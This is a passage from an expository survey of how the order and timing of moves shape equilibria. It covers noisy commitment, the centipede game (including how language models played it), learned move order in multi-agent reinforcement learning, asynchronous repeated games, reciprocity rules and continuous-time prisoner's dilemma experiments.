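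There is no equilibrium in which the labeller is always careful and the buyer trusts it. In such an equilibrium, the buyer would already know that the labeller was careful, so it would attribute a log entry of "quick" to an error and trust the labels anyway. The labeller could then be quick without losing the buyer's trust, and get 4 instead of 3. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the labeller is quick and the buyer always checks. This is true even if the log is wrong only once in a million times.

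van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. The labelling game has three equilibria with a 1% error rate:

| Labeller is careful | Buyer trusts if log says "careful" | Buyer trusts if log says "quick" | Labeller's average payoff |
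|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Never | 2.00 |
| 1% of the time | 51% of the time | Never | 2.01 |
| 99% of the time | Always | 49% of the time | 2.99 |

In the last of these, the labeller is occasionally quick, so the buyer learns something from the log. An entry of "quick" is equally likely to be true (0.01 × 0.99) or false (0.99 × 0.01). The buyer is then indifferent between trusting and checking, and it trusts just often enough to make the labeller indifferent too. The labeller gets almost the 3 it would get with a perfect log.

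A similar result holds for games with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that a little noise in how moves are observed leaves at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes nearly intact, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences such as exact ties.

However, players may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists. Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, examined Bagwell's example with many models of learning and evolution. Almost all the models could lead to the outcome without a first-mover advantage, and often only to that one. This favours Bagwell's conclusion for agents that learn by trial and error, even though van Damme and Hurkens are right about the equilibria. The problem goes away if the follower can read the leader's move exactly,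 as software often can.

### A known order with hidden moves

If Agent 2 knows that Agent 1 has already moved but can't see the move, the game still counts as simultaneous, so in standard theory knowing the order shouldn't affect what the agents do. But experiments suggest that knowing the order does affect how people play.

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, had people play a version of the format choice. In one condition, both players chose simultaneously. In another, one player chose first, and the second knew this but did not see the choice. The first player pursued their own preferred outcome more often than in the simultaneous condition, and the second gave in more often. Rapoport (1997), in *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*, reported similar effects in games about contributing to a public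 good.

One explanation is that the order serves as a convention that gives whoever went first their preferred outcome. Another is that people reason about an earlier move as if they could see it. Agent 2 might think that Agent 1, having gone first, picked A, and Agent 1 might expect Agent 2 to think so.

Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) tried to separate these explanations in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*. In a weak-link game, which resembles a stag hunt with more players, each player chooses how much effort to make and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort. All the players agree on which equilibrium is best, so nobody can use the first move to claim a personal favourite. The order of the hidden moves still affected people's choices slightly. This gives some support to the second explanation, but the larger effects in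 the battle of the sexes may be due more to the first.

Theorists have used the second explanation to predict that players will choose an equilibrium of the hidden-move game that would still be subgame-perfect if the moves were visible, when one exists. In the format choice, Chicken and the stag hunt, the predicted outcomes are the same as when the follower can see the leader's move. No equilibrium qualifies in matching pennies, because the only one depends on the follower being unable to see the leader's choice. Knowing the order can therefore help agents choose between equilibria, but it doesn't give a follower the information it would need to win at matching pennies.

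### Longer chains: the centipede game

Backward induction works for any number of turns, but its predictions become less plausible as the chain gets longer. The standard illustration is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to decide whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a version with six turns. Whoever takes gets 75% of the pot, the other player gets 25%, and the game ends:

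| Turn | Who decides | Pot | Taker gets | Other gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | Agent 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | Agent 1 | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | Agent 2 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 5 | Agent 1 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | Agent 2 | 240 | 180 | 60 |

If Agent 2 passes on the last turn, both get nothing in the "zero-end" version and half the pot each in the "fair-end" version. Either way, an agent that cares only about its own payoff prefers to take 180. Agent 1 expects this, so on turn 5 it prefers taking 150 to being left with 60. On any earlier turn n, taking gives 30n, while passing to an agent that will take on the next turn gives 10(n + 1), which is always less. Agent 1 should therefore take on the first turn, leaving the agents with 30 and 10, even though both would get more if either agent took on turn 3 or later.

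This reasoning can fail if an agent has even a little doubt that the other will take. Let q be the probability that the other agent passes on the next turn, and suppose that an agent that passes now will take at its next opportunity. On turn 1, passing gives Agent 1 an average of 90q + 20(1 − q), which exceeds the 30 from taking if q is above 1/7. The threshold rises to 1/3 on turn 2, 5/11 on turn 3 and 7/13 on turn 4, so passing requires increasing confidence that the other agent will pass too.

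If Agent 1 passes on turn 1, Agent 2 has to interpret a move that backward induction ruled out. It can treat the pass as a mistake and take the 60, or it can conclude that Agent 1 doesn't reason by backward induction and may well pass again. Agent 2 can't tell from the payoffs alone which interpretation is right.

Saponara and colleagues compared language models with people from an earlier experiment, in which 164 people played the zero-end version and 162 played the fair-end version. The prospect of a fair ending led those people to cooperate more, as did a high social value orientation, a measure of how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff relative to their own.

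The researchers tested eight models without step-by-step reasoning. They described each turn separately and measured the probability that the model would choose to take. Since the models weren't playing against an opponent, the results are closer to a set of plans than to records of actual games:

| Model | Default behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B | Took almost every time on most turns |
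| GPT-5.4 | Always took from turn 3 onwards |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Llama-3.3-70B | Less likely to take on turn 4, and on turn 6 of the fair-end version |
| GPT-5.1 | Always passed in the fair-end version; mostly took only late in the zero-end version |

GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3.5-9B were among the models that took almost every time, as backward induction predicts, but they probably didn't use backward induction, because they scored below 23% on a comprehension test about the rules. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 also played very differently, even though OpenAI released them less than six months apart. An agent that had learned to pass to GPT-5.1 could lose out if its partner were upgraded to GPT-5.4.

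Most models were more predictable than people and changed their play little when the ending changed. The researchers told the models to act like people with particular social value orientations, drawn from the human data. This reduced the average gap between the models' probabilities of taking and people's by 25% in the zero-end version and 36% in the fair-end version. Models with more generous profiles generally passed more often, except on the last turn of the zero-end version, where passing would have hurt both players. Even so, a program that tossed a coin on each turn matched the human results in the zero-end version better than six of the eight models.

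### Choosing the order for agents that learn

A designer who builds a whole team of agents can decide which of them goes first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Scheduling for Sequential Multi-Agent Decision Making in Stackelberg Games*, studied this choice in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They begin with a small game, shown here with Agent 1's payoff first:

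| | Agent 2 picks left | Agent 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks top** | 40, 40 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks bottom** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If Agent 1 leads, it can choose top and expect Agent 2 to reply with left, so each gets 40. If Agent 2 leads, Agent 1 will reply to either move with bottom, so Agent 2 chooses right and each gets 20. Both agents therefore do better if Agent 1 leads. As in the labelling game, the agent with a tempting option should move first, because it can then visibly give that option up.

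Liu and colleagues argue that changing the order of moves usually changes the equilibrium. With n agents, each order imposes n conditions on the agents' strategies. Two orders have the same equilibrium only if the same n strategies satisfy both sets of conditions, which is usually impossible. Exceptions include the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

A more important exception is a team whose members all receive the same reward. If the agents played perfectly and could see everything relevant, the first could play its part in the best joint plan and the others would complete it, whatever the order. The order can still matter in practice, because some orders may make learning easier or give the agents more useful information.

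The researchers tested this case on two simulated walking bodies, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, dividing control of each body's joints among several agents with a shared reward. They trained teams with every possible fixed order, and the results differed widely. In one case, an existing method called STEP earned a reward of only about 1,200 with one order and far more with the others.

The researchers' own method, Hierarchical Priority Adjustment (HPA), trains an additional policy to choose the order as the body moves. Every few steps, this policy looks at the current state and picks an order. The agents then act in that order, and each sees the actions of those before it. The table compares HPA's mean reward with that of HAPPO, the strongest of the four existing methods they tested:

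| Task | HPA | HAPPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2 groups of 3 | 5,176 | 4,502 | +15% |
| HalfCheetah, 3 groups of 2 | 5,345 | 5,100 | +5% |
| Walker2d, 2 groups of 3 | 4,532 | 3,461 | +31% |
| Walker2d, 3 groups of 2 | 4,232 | 3,785 | +12% |

HPA's advantage was larger on Walker2d, where the body also has to keep its balance. In the two-group version of HalfCheetah, HPA used each of the two orders about half the time, even though one of them was better when the order was fixed. This suggests that the best order depends on the body's current posture. But HPA also gives the agents an extra training reward based on how promising the chosen order seems. Some of the improvement may come from this reward, because the comparison with a fixed order doesn't separate its effect from the effect of choosing the order.

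The number of possible orders also grows quickly, from 6 for three groups to 720 for six separate agents. Liu and colleagues grouped the agents to keep the number manageable. This rules out some orders that might have worked better, and they acknowledge that the choice of groups also affects the results.

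## Repeated games with simultaneous or alternating moves

Agents that interact repeatedly can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds. This makes many outcomes stable that would not be stable in a single round, including cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In some repeated games the players move simultaneously in every round, while in others they alternate and each player's last action stands until its next turn. This timing can determine whether agents escape a bad outcome and recover from a mistake.

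### How repetition changes a game

Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma query the shared database every day, with no known last day. They may care less about later payoffs, perhaps because the arrangement could end. Economists represent this with a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, so a patient agent has a δ close to 1. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round, so receiving 10 in every round gives an average of 10.

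Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 10. If it defects, it gets 14 once and 4 from then on, for an average of 14(1 − δ) + 4δ, or 14 − 10δ. An agent therefore gains nothing by defecting if δ is at least 0.4. But it is also an equilibrium for both agents to always defect, however patient they are.

The folk theorem generalises this example. It owes its name to the fact that game theorists knew early versions before anyone published one. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. If two players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each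 more than its minimax. (With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition.)

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent's minimax payoff is 4, so patient agents could average 10 each, 5 each, or 12 and 5. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur.

### How alternation frees two agents from a bad protocol

Suppose two agents each choose an old or a new protocol for exchanging messages. Each gets 5 if both use the new protocol, 3 if both use the old one, and 0 if they use different ones. This is a pure coordination game, because the two agents' payoffs are equal in every outcome.

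If two agents choose protocols simultaneously in each round, they can stay on the old protocol forever, however patient they are. An agent that switches alone gets 0 in that round, and the other agent has no reason to follow if it expects the first to switch back in the next round.

*Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1997) showed that alternation removes this equilibrium. In its basic model, both players choose an action at the start. Player 1 can then change its action only in odd-numbered rounds and player 2 only in even-numbered ones, but both receive a payoff in every round. The argument works backwards from the good outcome.

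Once both agents use the new protocol, neither will leave it. To see why, let v be the lowest average payoff they could get from that position in any equilibrium. The agent whose turn it is can keep the new protocol, which gives it 5 now and at least v afterwards. Therefore v ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δv, which simplifies to v ≥ 5. No outcome gives more than 5, so v is exactly 5. The agents' payoffs are identical, so this holds whichever of them has the next turn.

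Now suppose only one agent uses the new protocol and the other moves next. Switching would give the other agent 5 in every round from then on. It can't do better, so it switches.

If both agents are on the old protocol, the one whose turn it is can therefore switch and expect the other to follow:

| Round | Who can change | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agent 2 | Old | Old | 3 |
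| 11 | Agent 1 | New | Old | 0 |
| 12 | Agent 2 | New | New | 5 |
| 13 onwards | Each in turn | New | New | 5 |

From round 11, this sequence is worth 5δ on average, while staying on the old protocol is worth 3, so switching is better if δ is above 0.6. With δ at 0.9, switching is worth 4.5 to Agent 1, while waiting for Agent 2 to switch first is worth only 4.35.

Patient agents would choose the new protocol from the start. Agent 2 does best to pick it because Agent 1 moves next and will match it. Agent 1 expects this, so it picks the new protocol too.

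Agent 2 might threaten to stay on the old protocol after Agent 1 switches, but carrying out the threat would reduce both agents' payoffs equally. This is why punishment doesn't work in a pure coordination game. Agent 1's switch matters because it is still in force when Agent 2 chooses, so Agent 2 doesn't have to guess which protocol Agent 1 will use next.

Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to turns that come at random, as long as no two players can move at the same time. They give investors in New York and Tokyo as an example of players who naturally choose at different times. In *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (1995), they argue that some games have so many equilibria only because players are assumed to move simultaneously.

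### Where the result stops

The result depends on the players having the same interests. Yoon (2001), in *A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games*, proved that patient players can otherwise sustain the usual wide range of outcomes even when they don't all move together. His theorem has two conditions:

- No player's payoffs are just another player's payoffs on a different scale.
- There is a limit to how many rounds can pass before every player has had a turn.

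All five of the small games meet the first condition. The protocol game doesn't.

The proof shows why this condition matters. If a player deviates from the agreed pattern, the others hold it to its minimax payoff for a while. They then move to an outcome that is worse for the offender than for them, which gives them a reason to carry out the punishment. No such outcome exists in the protocol game, because whatever hurts one agent hurts the other equally. When moves alternate, an offender may get another turn before the others can respond, so Yoon lengthens the punishment each time the player offends again.

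The folk theorem can still apply when agents agree on the best outcome. In the stag hunt, both agents prefer the joint project, but an agent that attempts it alone gets 0 while the other gets 3. Very patient agents who alternate moves can therefore end up in an equilibrium that gives each only slightly more than the 3 it could get from the safe task.

Moderately patient agents can do better in some games of this kind. If the safe task paid 1 instead of 3, Lagunoff and Matsui's argument would show that alternating agents always choose the joint project when δ is between 0.25 and about 0.53. Below 0.25, an agent won't accept a payoff of 0 for one round to get the project started. Above 0.53, the threat of later punishment might be enough to make an agent leave the project, so the argument no longer works. With a safe payoff of 3, the argument doesn't work for any value of δ.

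*Repeated Games with Asynchronous Moves* (Wen, 2002) gives a more general folk theorem, in which the lowest payoff that others can force on a patient player may depend on when each player can move. In the protocol game, alternating moves raise this minimum to almost 5, which rules out bad equilibria.

In the format choice, the agents disagree about which equilibrium is best, but a deadline can still determine which one they reach. In *Asynchronicity and coordination in common and opposing interest games* (2014), Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues studied such games where players have chances to revise their actions before a deadline. They found that, apart from special cases, only one equilibrium outcome remains. Which player prefers that outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise.

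### What one mistake does to reciprocating agents

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts from a baseline payoff of 4, and cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 4 and raises the other agent's by 10. A game with this structure is called a donation game. These effects don't depend on what the other agent does, so the agents can just as well take turns deciding whether to help. Vampire bats do something similar when they share blood with a hungry companion and receive some on another night.

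Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule for reciprocating. An agent that follows it cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Suppose two such agents cooperate until Agent 1 defects by mistake in round 2:

| Round | Simultaneous (Agent 1, Agent 2) | Alternating (Agent 1, then Agent 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate, cooperate | Cooperate, cooperate |
| 2 | **Defect**, cooperate | **Defect**, defect |
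| 3 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |
| 4 | Defect, cooperate | Defect, defect |
| 5 | Cooperate, defect | Defect, defect |

With simultaneous moves, Agent 2 retaliates in round 3 just as Agent 1 returns to cooperation. The two then take turns defecting and average 7 each. With alternating moves, Agent 2 copies the defection, Agent 1 then copies Agent 2's, and both soon get only 4. Either pattern lasts until one of them makes another mistake.

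Alternating moves aren't necessarily worse for tit-for-tat in the long run, though. When two tit-for-tat agents move simultaneously, they are in effect playing two separate alternating games. Agent 1's moves in odd rounds and Agent 2's in even rounds form one chain of replies, and the remaining moves form the other. A mistaken defection therefore causes further defections in only one chain. The alternating game has a single chain, so one mistaken defection makes both agents keep defecting, but one mistaken act of cooperation also gets both cooperating again. If both kinds of mistake are equally likely, tit-for-tat agents eventually cooperate half the time under either timing.

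Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, note that another well-known rule, win-stay lose-shift, can also work less well when moves alternate. This rule cooperates if both agents made the same move last time and defects otherwise. When moves are simultaneous, a mistake leads to one round of mutual defection before both agents cooperate again. When moves alternate, a mistake leaves the agents stuck in a cycle of two defections followed by one act of cooperation.

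A rule called firm-but-fair has the opposite strengths. It defects only if the agent cooperated last time and the other defected. The table shows what each agent averages after one mistake, once play has settled into a pattern:

| Rule both agents follow | Simultaneous | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 7 | 4 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 10 | 6 |
| Firm-but-fair | 7 | 10 |

When firm-but-fair agents alternate moves and Agent 1 defects by mistake, Agent 2 retaliates once, Agent 1 then cooperates, and Agent 2 goes back to cooperating. When they move simultaneously, Agent 1 cooperates in the same round in which Agent 2 retaliates. Agent 1 then retaliates in the next round, and the agents keep taking turns defecting. A designer who tests a reciprocal rule under one timing therefore can't assume that it will recover from mistakes under the other.

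Occasional forgiveness works whether moves are simultaneous or alternating. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat but ignores a defection with probability g. When moves alternate, an opponent that defects saves 4 now and, with probability 1 − g, loses 10 on the agent's next move. A patient opponent gains nothing by defecting if g is at most 0.6, which agrees with the conditions Sun and colleagues give for stable cooperation in alternating games. At that limit, the agent retaliates against only 40% of defections, so most mistakes have no further effect.

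### Whether populations learn to reciprocate

A rule can be stable once everyone uses it even if agents are unlikely to discover it. Researchers study which rules agents are likely to discover by simulating populations in which successful rules spread and new ones occasionally appear.

Sun and colleagues simulated an alternating donation game in which the players' behavior changes the environment. Cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 2 in a rich environment or 1.5 in a poor one. The environment is rich after two acts of cooperation and poor after a defection. If cooperation follows the defection, the environment recovers half the time. Each player follows a rule based on the environment, its own last move and the other player's last move. In populations of 50, players cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 28% when the environment was always rich and 13% when it was always poor.

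Those three figures come from alternating play, so they show the effect of the environment, not of timing. To study timing, Sun and colleagues ran simultaneous games with comparable environmental changes, and cooperation was generally more common in them. The main exception was when a new defection always spoiled the environment but a new act of cooperation only sometimes restored it. Earlier studies of fixed environments had found similar levels of cooperation under both timings. Alternation therefore seems to reduce cooperation because the environment can change between turns, which lets a player defect and leave the other to face more of the damage. Sun and colleagues also suggest that alternating moves create mistrust, but their simulated players only follow rules and have no beliefs about one another.

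In *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026) mathematically analyzed a repeated game in which two players take turns choosing whether to cooperate. They assumed that everyone in a population uses the same rule, which changes gradually as slightly different rules do better and replace it. A player that remembers one round has four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of its own and the other player's last moves. Let x be its probability of cooperating after both cooperated, and y its probability after it defected and the other cooperated. They proved that (1 − x)² + y² stays constant as the rule evolves. The two probabilities for when the other player defected obey a similar law.

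These laws mean that a population's starting point permanently limits how it can evolve. For example, if all four probabilities start at 1/2, the first quantity is 0.5. That quantity equals 1 for tit-for-tat, so this population can never evolve to play tit-for-tat. The researchers also found numerically that the resting points at which all four probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 are unstable.

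Balabanova and colleagues' model allows for any length of memory, but they worked out the evolution in detail only for a memory of one round. They conjecture that alternating and simultaneous play become more alike as memory grows, because the other player's latest move becomes a smaller part of what each player knows, but nobody has proved this yet.

*From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026) examines whether an equilibrium of a simultaneous repeated game would survive if one player could see the other's move in each round before choosing. The paper calls an equilibrium "leader-follower stable" if neither player would gain in the long run from seeing the other's move first. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be stable in this sense, because a follower that sees its partner cooperate learns only what it already expected, and defecting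 would still damage future cooperation.

In games with two players and two actions, they proved that a large class of equilibria with one round of memory is leader-follower stable. The class can't include every such equilibrium because in some games, such as matching pennies, an agent that saw the other's move would win every round. The result doesn't always hold for longer memories or for games with more than two actions.

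In *Breaking simultaneity in direct reciprocity models* (2026), one of the three researchers describes the paper's simulations as preliminary and reports that leaders often failed to learn conditional cooperation, even though they could use it in equilibrium. Cooperation in general didn't emerge reliably once moves were staggered. An agent that learns by trial and error may not find a reciprocal rule by itself, so it may need to start with one.

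### When the common clock is an artefact

Timing in a simulation also includes when agents revise their strategies. In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simple cooperators and defectors on a grid. Each played a version of the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, then copied whichever strategy had scored highest nearby. Cooperators survived in shifting clusters, which suggested that playing with neighbours could sustain cooperation even among agents with no memory.

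In Nowak and May's simulation, every player updated its strategy at the same time. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance repeated it in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) with players updating at different times, and cooperation vanished. They argued that simultaneous updating is a poor model of most real populations, whose members don't all reconsider their behaviour at once. The coexistence of cooperators and defectors that Nowak and May had found was therefore partly a result of updating every player simultaneously.

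Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators could survive staggered updating with other payoffs, so the dispute didn't show that cooperation on a grid always requires synchronised updates. Modellers should still vary the updating schedule before attributing a result to the players' incentives.

### When the order of moves stops mattering

*Protocol invariance and the timing of decisions in dynamic games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2016) identifies a broad class of games whose equilibria stay nearly the same when the order of moves within each period changes. Doraszelski and Escobar call this order the "protocol" and such games "protocol invariant".

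Suppose two companies' agents repeatedly decide how much to spend on improving their services. Three conditions make the order of their decisions unimportant:

- Periods are short.
- A decision changes the situation only with some probability, which is small in any one period. More spending makes an improvement likelier but doesn't guarantee it.
- Each agent's decision contributes separately to current payoffs and to the chance of change.

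If one agent chooses first, its spending will almost never produce an improvement before the other chooses, so the second agent has almost nothing new to respond to. Similarly, if attempts to switch in the protocol game succeed only occasionally, the agents will almost never switch at the same moment, even if they always try together.

The result concerns Markov perfect equilibria, in which players ignore any history that no longer affects payoffs. In the donation game, it therefore doesn't cover tit-for-tat, in which an agent retaliates for a past defection that has no effect on what it can earn now.

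## Fast reactions and continuous-time play

An agent that defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma has an advantage only until the other agent responds. If both can change their actions at any moment, the length of that advantage depends on the reaction lag, the time between one player's move and the earliest reply to it. When the lag is short, a player gains little by defecting and loses little by being betrayed. People in experiments cooperate much more when they can react quickly, even if they know exactly when the game will end.

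### What a defection is worth

Suppose two agents share the database for 60 seconds, and the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are now points per second. Either agent can switch between cooperating and defecting at any time. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 600 points.

Agent 2 cooperates until it notices a defection, which takes it d seconds, and then defects until the end. Agent 1 is thinking of defecting with R seconds left. If it does:

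- for d seconds it gets 14 instead of 10, a gain of 4d;
- for the other R − d seconds it gets 4 instead of 10, a loss of 6(R − d).

Agent 1 gains by defecting only if 4d is more than 6(R − d), so R must be below 5d/3, or about 1.67d. That limits the gain to the last 12.5 seconds when the lag is 7.5 seconds, and to the last 1.67 seconds when the lag is 1 second.

A short lag also reduces how much an agent loses by trying to escape mutual defection. An agent that starts cooperating alone gets 0 points per second instead of 4 until the other responds. With a 1-second lag, it loses 4 points, and if the other agent then cooperates too, both gain 6 points per second from then on.

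However, the calculation assumes that Agent 2 would otherwise cooperate to the end. If Agent 1 expects Agent 2 to defect with 2 seconds left, Agent 1 does best to defect one lag earlier, with 3 seconds left. Agent 2 can expect this and defect with 4 seconds left, and so on back to the start. If we treat the minute as a series of rounds that each last one lag, the only Nash equilibrium outcome is for both to defect throughout, however short the lag.

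The economist Roy Radner showed in 1986 that agents lose very little by ignoring this reasoning. Let x be the payoff for defecting alone, y the payoff for mutual defection, and T the number of rounds. Suppose Agent 1 plans to cooperate until the last round unless Agent 2 defects first, and Agent 2 does defect first. Agent 1 should have defected one round before Agent 2. It got 10 instead of x in that round and 0 instead of y in the next, so it lost x + y − 10 in total, or an average of (x + y − 10)/T per round.

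With our payoffs, this is 8/T, or 1 point per round in a game of 8 rounds and 0.13 points per round in a game of 60. The loss is never larger than this, no matter when Agent 2 defects. Conditional cooperation is therefore close to an equilibrium in a long game. Economists call it an epsilon-equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing its strategy.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, adapted Radner's argument to games with a reaction lag. An agent that waits too long loses at most 8d points with our payoffs. An agent that defects z seconds before the other would have done loses 6(z − d), as long as z is at least d. Both losses are relative to defecting exactly one lag before the other agent:

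| Reaction lag | Largest loss from waiting too long | Loss from defecting 20 seconds before the other |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 seconds | 60 | 75 |
| 1 second | 8 | 114 |

With the longer lag, an agent that doesn't know when the other will defect could lose almost as much by waiting as by defecting early. Shortening the lag reduces the risk of waiting to 8 points out of a possible 600, far less than the agent risks by defecting early. But the argument only works for agents willing to forgo a small gain. Two agents that pursue every point, and expect the same of each other, could still defect from the start.

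### A game with no last step

In idealized continuous time, players can react with no lag. Backward induction then cannot start, because the game has no last moment before the end. There is always another moment between any given moment and the end.

Agents also no longer gain by defecting first. Suppose each agent plans to defect at a chosen time, or as soon as the other does. If Agent 1 plans to defect after 40 seconds and Agent 2 would have waited longer, both switch at the same instant, so Agent 1 gains nothing and loses up to 20 seconds of cooperation. If Agent 2 defects before then, Agent 1's plan makes no difference. Planning to cooperate to the end is therefore never worse than planning to defect earlier, and is sometimes better.

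When players can react instantly, their strategies may not determine what happens. *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games* (Kamada and Rao, 2023) gives an example in which no outcome is consistent with the players' strategies. Each agent must act at each of the times 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on if nobody has acted before. Nobody can be the first to act, because the rule already required them to act at an earlier time in the sequence. But if nobody acts, they also break the rule.

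Other strategies are consistent with several outcomes. Suppose both agents cooperate at time 0 and afterwards defect if the other has ever defected. They might cooperate throughout, or they might both defect at every moment after time 0. The second outcome also follows the rule because there is no first moment after time 0, so every defection comes after an earlier one by the other agent.

Theorists have to restrict the strategies to avoid these problems, and two well-known attempts reached very different conclusions about the prisoner's dilemma. Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treated continuous time as the limit of shorter and shorter rounds and capped how often a player can switch. They then repeatedly removed weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, this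 leaves only full cooperation at all times.

Bergin and MacLeod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, instead required players to hold their actions fixed for a short time after any history, a condition they called inertia. They looked for epsilon-equilibria and let both the delay and the permitted error shrink towards zero. Almost any pattern of play is then possible if it gives each player at least the payoff from mutual defection, which is 4 in our game. This resembles the folk theorem for games with no known end, though here the end is known.

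The two results are compatible because they count different equilibria. Mutual defection can be an equilibrium even with instant reactions, since an agent gains nothing by cooperating with one that will always defect. Bergin and MacLeod included such equilibria, while Simon and Stinchcombe excluded them by assuming that players avoid dominated strategies. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether fast reactions will lead to cooperation.

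### How people play when they can react quickly

Friedman and Oprea tested these predictions with students in California. Anonymous pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, and each player then got a new partner. In the continuous version, players could switch at any time and see the other's switch almost immediately. Another version split the minute into eight rounds of 7.5 seconds, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each round. In the one-shot version, only the choices at the end of the minute counted, and neither player saw the other's until then.

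The researchers used four sets of payoffs, the first of which is the one in our table. In each, mutual cooperation paid 10 and cooperating alone paid 0. These are the median shares of time that both players cooperated, once they had played 12 games:

| Defecting alone (x) | Mutual defection (y) | Continuous | Eight rounds | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
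| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four sets | | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

The payoffs mattered a great deal with eight rounds but much less in continuous time. One reason is the reaction lag, d. Defecting against a conditional cooperator raises a player's payoff only when the time remaining, R, is below d(x − y)/(10 − y). With eight rounds, the lag is 7.5 seconds, so defecting helps only in the last 12.5 seconds under the first set of payoffs and the last 37.5 seconds under the fourth. In continuous time, the median player responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds, which reduces those periods to about 1 and 3 seconds.

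Each player's starting action was random, so most pairs didn't begin with mutual cooperation. But 95% of those pairs reached it, typically within 3 seconds. In almost half of cases, the pair then cooperated without a break until the end. Most of the others had a single break, usually with less than 3 seconds left. When someone defected before the last 10 seconds, the pair went back to cooperating 85% of the time. A few players repeatedly defected for an instant and switched back before their partner could respond, which earned them a fraction of a cent.

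Friedman and Oprea also derived a formula for how much people would cooperate. They assumed that each player waits until near the end to defect, that players' planned times are evenly spread over this final stretch, and that nobody minds a small loss. If τ is the lag as a fraction of the game, the predicted share of time in mutual cooperation is

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y),

or zero if this is negative. The share should therefore fall in a straight line as the lag grows.

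To test this, they ran further sessions with x = 18 and y = 4, dividing the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 rounds. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 rounds, 47% with 8, 72% with 15, 86% with 30 and 93% with 60. The median results were close to these predictions. Cooperation did not develop with 2 or 4 rounds, and with 60 it approached the level in continuous time.

This is good evidence that the length of the lag matters, because the payoffs and the length of the game stayed the same. It is weaker evidence for the explanation. The formula depends on convenient assumptions about people's strategies, and Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that other epsilon-equilibria would give other predictions. Also, a player in continuous time could rarely gain even one cent by defecting, so the results don't show whether people would still cooperate if they could gain a large sum by defecting.

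### When the ending is unknown

Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, studied how the ending affects cooperation. Their 240 subjects in Bologna could switch actions every 0.16 seconds and played 23 games, each with a different partner. Some played games with a known length of 20 or 60 seconds. For others, the game could end at any moment, with an average length of 20 or 60 seconds. The table shows the average share of time that players cooperated:

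| Length | Known ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In the short games, people cooperated more when they knew the ending. The medians differed even more, at 79.2% with a known ending and 47.0% without one. Pedro Dal Bó had found in 2005 that a known ending reduced cooperation in short games with separate rounds, as backward induction would suggest.

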